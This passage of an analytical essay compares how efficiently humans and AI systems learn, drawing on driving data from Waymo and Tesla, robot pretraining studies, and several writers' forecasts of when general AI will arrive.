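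The evidence on his own example, a new programming language, is mixed. *LLM Benchmark 2026*, one person's unreviewed project, tested 16 models on an unfamiliar language and compared the results with their Python scores. Two versions of Gemini 3 scored only 7 and 10 percentage points lower. Every other model scored at least 28 points lower, and for 14 of the 16 models, the most common failure was reverting to Python. So only a few models could learn the language without new training. The project did not test people, and programmers also carry over habits from languages they know.

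Patel's claim is stronger for skills the learner has to retain. In the Sleep experiment, training on one passage raised the share of correct answers by only 1.5 percentage points, and most people would probably remember more from a single reading. Aycock's team found that Gemini learned less Kalamang from training on the book's sentences than from having them in its prompt.

Lasting learning doesn't always need a lot of data, though. Aycock and colleagues also trained a small Meta translation model, which could already translate 200 languages, for about an hour on the book's 1,200 or so example sentences. It then scored 34.2 on translation into Kalamang, against 34.4 for Gemini with the whole book in its prompt, though it did worse on translation into English. Its earlier translation training was evidently a useful prior. SEAL and Sleep also got more from a passage without further outside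 text, using only computation to rewrite it and train further. The extra examples a model needs don't all have to come from human experts, but Patel could fairly reply that a person needs far fewer examples from any source.

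## Teenage drivers and self-driving cars

Driving is probably the most popular example of the brain's sample efficiency. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts a teenager's practice at about 20 hours. That may be a little low, since other writers say 30 and California requires 50 supervised hours from learners under 18. At 25 miles an hour, 20 to 50 hours is 500 to 1,250 miles.

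Self-driving cars have driven much further than teenage learners. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Tesla's system, FSD (Supervised), steers and brakes by itself but needs an attentive person in the driver's seat. Particle.news' *Tesla FSD Passes 10 Billion Miles With Consumer Autonomy Still Distant* gives Tesla's own count as just over 10 billion miles, including 3.76 billion on city streets. Tesla's *Article 39* counts nearly 2 billion supervised miles in 2025. Waymo's cars have therefore driven over half a million times as far as a teenager with 20 hours of practice, and Tesla's 20 million times as far.

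### Sixteen years before the first lesson

A teenage driver has already spent sixteen years learning to see, move, judge speed and guess what other people are about to do, much of it while watching traffic from the pavement or the back seat. Patel takes this into account but still claims that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

The result depends on which hours and which miles we count. A 16-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 93,000 waking hours. If we count only time spent in cars, at an hour a day, the total is about 5,800. Waymo has also driven many more miles than it needed to get started. The company said in January 2020 that its cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a person behind the wheel, and it opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix that October. The table shows the cars' driving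 hours as a multiple of the teenager's hours, assuming average speeds of 25 miles an hour for Waymo and 40 for Tesla.

| Teenager's experience | Waymo by January 2020 | Waymo by June 2026 | Tesla, 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of practice | 40,000 | 540,000 | 12.5 million |
| Practice and an hour a day in cars | 140 | 1,900 | 43,000 |
| Practice and all waking hours | 9 | 120 | 2,700 |

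If all the teenager's waking hours count, as Patel proposes, only Tesla's total reaches Patel's range, and only if Tesla's system learned from every mile. The smallest ratio, 9, makes Waymo look better than it should, because its first public service covered a small suburban area with good weather, and its engineers added detailed maps, laser sensors and billions of miles of simulated driving. On the other hand, most of what a child sees at home or at school has little to do with traffic.

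A driving lesson also gives the learner more information than an hour of video, because the instructor explains the rules and corrects the learner's own mistakes. A reader in an online discussion with Byrnes pointed out that people can look for the information they lack, while most pretraining uses data that someone else produced.

### What counts as being able to drive

Passing a driving test is a low standard. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reported in 2017 that American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash 3.9 times as often per mile as drivers aged 18 and over. New drivers also keep learning after the test. In 2003 Daniel Mayhew and colleagues found that new drivers in Nova Scotia had about 40% fewer crashes in their seventh month of driving alone than in their first.

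Waymo compares its cars with all the drivers in the areas where it operates:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

If the ratio of 3.9 also holds for injury crashes in these cities, a 16-year-old has about 15 injury crashes per million miles, 22 times Waymo's rate. That driver would still have only about a 1 in 14,000 chance of an injury crash on a five-mile test route, so passing the test is almost no evidence of a low crash rate. A person with twenty hours of practice is still a novice and doesn't match Waymo's record. Most people may never match it, although drunk and tired drivers raise the average human crash rate.

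Waymo's figures come from its own analysis and cover city streets, not freeways. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by car insurers, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind usually reported to police. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* adds that the institute's study covered 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes, but that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than people's.

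Tesla's safety figures are much harder to use. The company reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD (Supervised), against one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. The first figure is for a computer and a person driving together. To get the second, Tesla estimates how many vehicles were in crashes where a passenger vehicle needed towing, then divides the miles driven by all American vehicles by that estimate. It counts collisions differently for its own cars. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls the company's report "marketing puffery" and notes that the cars in the American average are also older.

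Electrek reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, about four times the human rate in similar conditions. That ratio is probably too high, because robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that human drivers often don't report. Still, Tesla has nearly 37 times Waymo's mileage but no comparable evidence of safe unsupervised driving. Waymo's cars carry more sensors and use detailed maps, so mileage alone is weak evidence of how much experience a car needs.

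### Miles to learn and miles to prove safety

A company may need far more driving to show that a car is safe than to make it safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of a death in any one mile was F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A fleet with exactly this rate would drive n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than people, we need this probability to be at most 5%:

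$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{-3.00}{-1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles.}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance. Showing only that their death rate is no worse than the human rate takes less data than estimating it to within 20%, which requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would take 400 years to drive.

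Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million required, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. If we count deaths regardless of fault, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet with the human death rate would have one death or none only 5% of the time. The national death rate is also a rough standard for cars that mostly use city streets.

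Nobody asks teenagers to show with 95% confidence that they are no more likely than average to be in a fatal crash, and no teenager could. Waymo described its mileage in a September 2026 statement as over 300 human lifetimes of driving, so a person would need about 300 lifetimes to show this. The driverless miles also came after Waymo had judged the system good enough to drive alone. The company can still learn from them, but they are a poor measure of how much driving the system needed to reach that level.

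Tesla makes a stronger case that the miles themselves are useful for learning. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in early 2026 that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data. He had earlier suggested 6 billion. His reason was that unusual situations vary so much. A car company may want many examples of something that happens once in a million miles, such as a ladder falling off a truck. A teenager with 500 miles of practice has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of having seen this happen, but already knows what ladders are and that hitting one is dangerous.

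Tesla may use only a small part of its mileage for training. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, a post on a vendor's blog, reports that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy gave a total of 12 billion miles driven and said the training data was worth more than 1,000 lifetimes of driving. Waymo estimates a lifetime of driving at about 900,000 miles, so 1,000 lifetimes would be 900 million miles, less than a tenth of the total. Tesla hasn't published the data behind either of Elluswamy's figures.

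### The size of the car's computer

A self-driving car has to react in a fraction of a second, so it carries its own computer, which limits the size of its network. With 32 gigabytes of memory, roughly what a recent Tesla has, the computer could hold at most 32 billion parameters at one byte each. By the earlier estimate, a brain's synapses store 60 to 600 terabytes, about 2,000 to 20,000 times as much. Smaller networks need more data to reach the same performance, so some of the gap in driving may come from the hardware rather than the learning method.

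This argument has a weakness, because the network that learns doesn't have to be the one in the car. A company can train a large model in a data centre and then train a small one to imitate it, a technique called distillation. If size were the main obstacle, the large model could learn from a modest amount of real driving and produce as many examples as the small one needed. The small model might still be unable to store everything the large one learned. The car's computer therefore limits how well the car can drive, but it is a less convincing explanation for why companies collect so much data.

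### Eighteen years of experience and 30 hours of driving

In 2026 Byrnes agreed that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving with Waymo's whole dataset is unfair, and offered a version he thinks is fair. In his version, any known general learning method would get the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He says no known method would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

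This removes the objection about priors, since both learners get a childhood. Byrnes also expected people to reply that such a system would be too big for a car or cost too much to train. He rejected both replies but did not give his reasons there.

The essayist he was commenting on gave roughly the first reply. He thought it about 60% likely that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the program that plans inside its own model of an Atari game, could learn to drive as well as a person. It would need over 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's onboard computer and about two years of varied real driving. He also conceded that researchers still lack a few ideas about how to train a model of the world that transfers to new situations.

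That 60% is a guess, and nobody has built the system. Even if he is right, two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times a teenager's 30. But it is less than a fifth of a teenager's waking hours so far, and the program would have no other experience. His proposal would therefore rebut the claim that machines need more experience in total, but it would not answer Byrnes's question about the 30 hours.

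Byrnes's inference from what companies have done is also weaker than it looks. Waymo began in 2009, long before large pretrained models existed, and a company with a working system has little reason to start again with a method that might not fit in its cars. The absence of such a system is some evidence that no known method would work, but an actual attempt would be better evidence.

### Robots and cars that start with a pretrained model

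Some researchers have tried smaller versions of this experiment. They start with a vision-language model, whose pretraining on pictures and text stands in for a teenager's childhood, and then train it to control a robot or choose a car's path.

In *RT-2* (2023), Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much pretraining with general pictures and text helps a robot. They trained two copies of a 5-billion-parameter model on the same robot demonstrations. The copy that started from random parameters succeeded in 9% of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, while the pretrained copy succeeded in 42%. This is strong evidence that the pretraining helps, although the experiment didn't measure how many more demonstrations the first copy would have needed to catch up.

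The closest result for driving is *Poutine* (2025), by Luke Rowe and colleagues. They took a pretrained 3-billion-parameter model and trained it further on 83 hours of ordinary driving and 11 hours of difficult situations from Waymo. Then they refined it with fewer than 500 moments for which people had rated possible paths. The model won a 2025 Waymo contest in which a program sees recorded camera images and proposes the car's path for the next five seconds. Before the refinement, its paths scored nearly as well on Waymo's validation examples as the ones the expert driver had taken.

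Poutine trained on 94 hours of recorded driving, only three to five times a teenager's practice, but it never drove a car. In a recording, a bad choice doesn't change what happens next, whereas on the road a small steering error puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar position, where another error is more likely. Poutine also trained on descriptions of the driving scenes written by a much larger model.

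Robots that act in the real world have needed somewhat more data. Physical Intelligence trained its model π0.5 (2025) on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes, plus a great deal of data from other robots and the web. The robots could then clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never entered, though they still made mistakes. Wayve, a British self-driving company, reported in 2025 that a system trained mainly in Britain drove about as well in the United States after 500 hours of American data. That is more than the few hours a British driver on holiday usually needs to adjust, but it is still tiny compared with the mileage of Waymo or Tesla.

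Pretraining has therefore cut the task-specific data needed from millions of hours to hundreds in some cases, though at a lower standard than a public robotaxi has to meet. The part of the gap that Byrnes described remains. A sixteen-year-old with general experience can drive alone in ordinary traffic after a few dozen hours of practice, and no published system has done the same. Nobody knows how many hours today's best pretrained models would need to reach a novice's crash rate. Car companies have little reason to find out, because they couldn't sell rides in a robotaxi that crashed that often.

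## Forecasting general AI from the gap in learning

Four writers draw different forecasts from the gap between human and machine learning. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects someone to discover a much better, brain-like learning method, after which general AI could arrive suddenly. Yarrow Bouchard argues in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) that general AI is far away because nobody knows how to close the gap. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) claims that developers already know most of the parts they need, but that using them will take more computation. Patel thinks the gap is real, but that AI can take over a lot of work even if the gap remains.

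The size of the gap in learning isn't enough to predict when general AI will arrive. A forecaster also has to judge whether general AI needs human-like learning, and estimate how hard the missing method is to find and how much it would cost to run.

| | Does general AI need human-like learning? | How hard is the method to find? | How much computation would it take? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
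| Byrnes | Yes | Probably 5 to 25 years of research | About one gaming chip | Probably 2030 to 2050 |
| Bouchard | Yes | Very unlikely within ten years | No estimate | Under 1 in 5,000 by the end of 2034 |
| *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* | In part | Most parts are known | Probably over 1,000 times the best gaming chip | No date |
| Patel | Not for common tasks | AI researchers might find it | No estimate | No date |

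In the outlines below, the premise in bold is the one that decides the date.

### Byrnes's brain-like method

1. The human cortex is roughly one learning procedure, simple enough for a genome to describe, and it can learn to do science or run a company.
2. Language models lack this procedure and will never become general AI.
3. One gaming chip, the kind people buy to play video games, could run the procedure and train it from scratch.
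4. Once the method does anything impressive, superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) is at most two years away.
5. **Researchers will probably find the method in 5 to 25 years.**

Conclusion: general AI will probably arrive between 2030 and 2050, with very little warning.

The ferret experiments support the first premise for two sensory areas, but not for the whole cortex. Byrnes mostly asserts the second, though he gives a reason for it. Language models get nearly all their ability by imitating human text, so he expects them to stall near what people already know. Children don't depend on imitation as much. In Nicaragua, deaf children who had no grammatical language around them created one, and Byrnes doubts that a model trained without any language would do the same.

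He thinks the new method would need less than a thousandth of the computation that companies used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²², close to the lowest estimate for a human lifetime. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Ten of them at full speed would take

$$\frac{2\times10^{22}}{10\times10^{15}} = 2\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 23\ \text{days},$$

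which roughly agrees with his guess of a couple of weeks. Carlsmith's central figure gives 10²⁴ FLOP for a lifetime, but a thousand H100s could do even that in 12 days, and many companies could afford to rent them. Memory is a more serious problem for the gaming chip. A large one has about 32 gigabytes, while a brain's synapses store at least 60 terabytes by the earlier estimate. Byrnes must therefore assume that general AI can do without nearly all of that storage.

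Byrnes supports the fourth premise with AlphaZero, which learned without human games. Such a program takes a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled player, but little more to make superhuman. One critic replied that a cruder and more expensive version of the method would probably work first. Someone could run that version on a huge cluster of chips, perhaps combined with a language model, and automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The critic added that language models took many years to develop even though they too have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain. This is a good reason to expect more warning than Byrnes does, but it is weak evidence about the date.

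The date comes from the fifth premise, and Byrnes admits that nobody knows when the method will arrive. He won't rule out 2030, because language models went from not existing to GPT-4 in five years. He won't rule out 2050 either, because people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, as they did with wheels on suitcases. Neither reason involves sample efficiency. In his comments on the essay, he says he bases his low estimate of computation mainly on what the brain seems to compute, much less on how little data it needs.

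### Bouchard's case for a distant date

1. General AI must learn new things quickly from little data.
2. Current AI learns thousands of times more slowly than people.
3. More data and computation can't make up for this.
4. **Nobody knows how to close the gap, and researchers are very unlikely to close it within ten years.**

The conclusion is that the chance of general AI by the end of 2032 is below 1 in 1,000. Bouchard later added that the chance by the end of 2034 is below 1 in 5,000.

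The first premise depends partly on how general AI is defined. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), Bouchard defines it as a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as a person does. An AI that could do nearly all mental work, but only after very inefficient training, would not meet this definition, though it might still meet an employer's needs.

Bouchard supports the second premise by comparing how long humans and AI play the video game StarCraft II. Someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have played for about 23 years, far more than any real professional. Bouchard says DeepMind's AlphaStar played against itself for 60,000 years, over 2,500 times as long. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* calculates only about 13,300 years from DeepMind's published figures, which would make the ratio about 580. Neither figure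 for AlphaStar includes the 971,000 human games it first learned from.

For the third premise, Bouchard cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that it would take five times as much electricity as the world generates in a year to increase language models' reinforcement learning by as large a factor as developers already have. That would be decisive if methods stayed the same, but algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year.

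Bouchard's point about missing data is harder to answer. Because psychotherapy is private, there are almost no recordings of it, and few of closed-door business negotiations. Work also changes. For example, some top StarCraft players believe AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because its opponents played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while it could not learn from them.

The fourth premise rests on a list of six unsolved problems: planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. This claim was already doubtful in 2025 and is harder to defend now that GPT-6 Astra has learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people. Dreamer 4 also learned a good deal about Minecraft from video, though its learning was mostly limited to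 that game.

Even if all six problems are unsolved, Bouchard is much too confident in giving odds of 1 in 5,000 for general AI by the end of 2034. Bouchard also says that nobody can tell whether general AI is 30, 60 or 120 years away. Those odds work out to about 1 in 45,000 a year if they are spread evenly over the nine years, and at that rate the chance of general AI would take about 31,000 years to reach 50%. Bouchard can hold both views only by assuming that the yearly chance is almost zero now and will rise enormously later, but someone who can't predict how the research will go has no basis for that assumption.

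### Closing the gap with known parts

1. Much of the apparent gap comes from unequal comparisons, such as an experienced person against a network that starts with random parameters.
2. Known methods can close most of what remains.
3. Most of these methods save data by using more computation.
4. **Developers mainly need to combine and scale up these methods, without discovering a wholly new one.**

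Conclusion: general AI need not be far away, but nobody will train it on a gaming chip.

The methods include planning inside a learned model of the world, replaying old experience, generating practice material and using larger networks. The essayist also asks whether the brain has a better rule for adjusting its connections. Gradient descent sends precise error signals backwards through the whole network, which neurons don't seem able to do. Neuroscientists have proposed rules that use local, noisy signals, but so far these do worse than gradient descent on large networks.

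Inborn rewards are a more promising explanation. Evolution gave people curiosity, which leads them to try unfamiliar things even when nothing else rewards them. DeepMind gave Agent57 a bonus for reaching new situations, which helped it in Atari games where points are rare. A simple novelty reward may be easy to reproduce, but evolution tuned the full set of human rewards over hundreds of millions of years.

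The essay is convincing about unequal comparisons but less convincing about how close the known methods are to a complete solution. These methods have worked best one at a time or in small, well-defined settings. The essayist concedes that nobody has built a model of the world broad enough to train a language model in. One reader remarked that the problem is no more solved than transformers were 20 years before anyone published them. For language, the gap in learning is still a factor of thousands even when models use more parameters and computation.

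The essay gives no year for general AI, but its disagreement with Byrnes about computation affects whether governments could control the technology. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was public, so monitoring large data centres would achieve little. If the essay is right, only organisations with a lot of hardware could do it, and governments could find them.

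### Patel on work that AI can do without closing the gap

1. AI learns far less efficiently than people, and larger models of the current kind won't change that.
2. Companies can still train AI to do common tasks, because they spread the cost over billions of uses.
3. Jobs full of unfamiliar problems need better learning.
4. **AI systems that learn inefficiently may or may not be able to discover a better way to learn.**

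Conclusion: AI can automate much common work soon, but the date of general AI depends on a question that Patel leaves open.

Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now, because their work often involves things a model hasn't practised and AI makes them more productive.

An invented example shows how wasteful training can pay. A clerk needs 100 hours of practice to learn to check a certain kind of insurance claim. A model needs a million times as much, or 100 million hours, and each simulated hour costs 50 cents, so training costs $50 million. Checking one claim costs $30 if a clerk does it and $1 if the model does. The company saves $29 on each claim and recovers its money after

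$$\frac{50{,}000{,}000}{29} \approx 1.7\ \text{million claims.}$$

If there are 100 million such claims a year, that takes about six days. The model's disadvantage also looks smaller when we count everyone who has to learn the skill. If each clerk handles 1,000 claims a year at an hour per claim, the work takes 100,000 clerks, who together need 10 million hours of practice. The model needs only ten times that.

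In general, training pays when

$$N \times T \times s > C,$$

where N is the number of uses per year, T is the number of years before the skill goes out of date, s is the saving per use and C is the cost of training.

Rare work has a small N. With only 2,000 claims a year, the company would save $58,000 a year and need more than 860 years to recover its $50 million. Fast-changing work has a small T. If the rules changed every five days and each change required full retraining, the company would save only about $40 million before the next change, so it would lose money even on the common claims.

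The example favors the company by assuming that practice is always available at 50 cents an hour. If one hour in a thousand needed a specialist to write or mark an exercise for $100, training would cost another $10 million. For psychotherapy, the practice material might not exist at any price. But the example also assumes full retraining, which is often unnecessary because a model can follow a new rule from its prompt. People keep an advantage mainly in work that is too rare or changeable to train a model for and too hard to explain in a prompt.

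### Hassabis and LeCun in 2026

Hassabis agrees that AI still lacks human-like learning, but he now expects general AI much sooner than he did in January. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Hassabis then put it five to ten years away and said it might need one or two more breakthroughs. He listed learning from a few examples and learning continuously among the missing abilities. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he thought general AI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five. By October his estimate was two to three years.

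His expected date therefore moved from 2031–2036 to 2028–2029 in nine months. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes the change partly to progress with agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In April he still named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved. His date depends on how soon someone solves them, and the reports of his forecast don't explain why that should take only two or three years. He has acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments and economists take AI seriously, which is a reason to be careful with his numbers.

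Hassabis sets a high standard for general AI, which he says must have all human cognitive abilities. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes a test he proposed, which is whether an AI could make Einstein's 1905 discoveries using only what people knew by 1901. Few people could pass that test, so here he asks for more than the ability to do ordinary mental work.

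LeCun told a Davos audience that nobody will reach human-level intelligence by training language models or by training on text alone. His evidence was that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, but we still have no household robots or cars that can drive themselves anywhere. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called language models a dead end in July. In September he said at Sciences Po in Paris that they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

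His company, AMI Labs, is working on world models, like the one in which Dreamer 4 practised. His design predicts a more abstract description of the world instead of every word or pixel. None of these reports includes a date from him. Even if language models are a dead end, we can't infer from that how long the alternative will take. A world model may not require abandoning the transformer, since Dreamer 4 is built on one.

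### Mathematics, longer tasks and automated research

Recent results in mathematics have weakened one of Bouchard's arguments. In 2025 Bouchard asked why no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

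These results also weaken the argument that imitation keeps language models near what people already know, since a new proof goes beyond existing knowledge. But mathematics is unusually well suited to a system that learns inefficiently, because a program can check many answers automatically, letting a model practise millions of times without a person marking its work. The results show that a system can become extremely good at a difficult subject without learning as efficiently as people do, as Patel would expect.

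The research organisation METR estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 50%, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks.

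Extending the trend to a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long as 16 hours, takes about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, a typical recent estimate, AI would reach that length in July 2028, 28 months after the March 2026 test. At seven months, the average rate from 2019 to 2025, it would do so in the spring of 2030. Bouchard objects that nobody should extend a trend without understanding what causes it. That objection is especially strong here, because someone who works on a project for a year learns a great deal from it, and a model could succeed at half of a set of separate 16-hour tasks without being able to learn that way.

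AI companies' reports on automated research are relevant to the question Patel left open. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the intern completed successfully needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but these figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

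*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a less encouraging result from an independent test. It gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often AI research succeeds, but they suggest that AI still has difficulty judging what counts as a good result.

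The reports describe agents that now do much more than earlier tools but still depend on people. This doesn't fit well with Byrnes's expectation that language models will help find the missing method only as ordinary research tools do, or with Bouchard's view that a system that can't adapt quickly can't do research at all. An AI system also doesn't need to learn efficiently itself to discover an efficient learning method, just as evolution produced the brain by an extremely wasteful search. AI systems doing research could try many ideas on small networks, though they would still need to recognise which would work at a larger scale.

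### Slower expert forecasts

Many experts expect general AI much later than Hassabis does. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters 2047. The experts' two answers imply a roughly 40% chance of general AI by 2050. The survey's definition of general AI was demanding, requiring it to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

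In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. They used a different definition, which may explain some of the difference between these dates. An AI might do most office work in 2032 and still fail the survey's test because of a few occupations in which data is scarce or the work changes quickly.

Bouchard cites experts' late dates as a sign that expecting no general AI by 2032 is not unusual. But a median around 2050 allows a substantial chance of general AI before 2035 and doesn't support odds of 1 in 5,000. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Those benchmarks mostly measure performance on prepared tasks, so experts could underestimate AI's scores and still be right that learning rare or changing work will take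 much longer.
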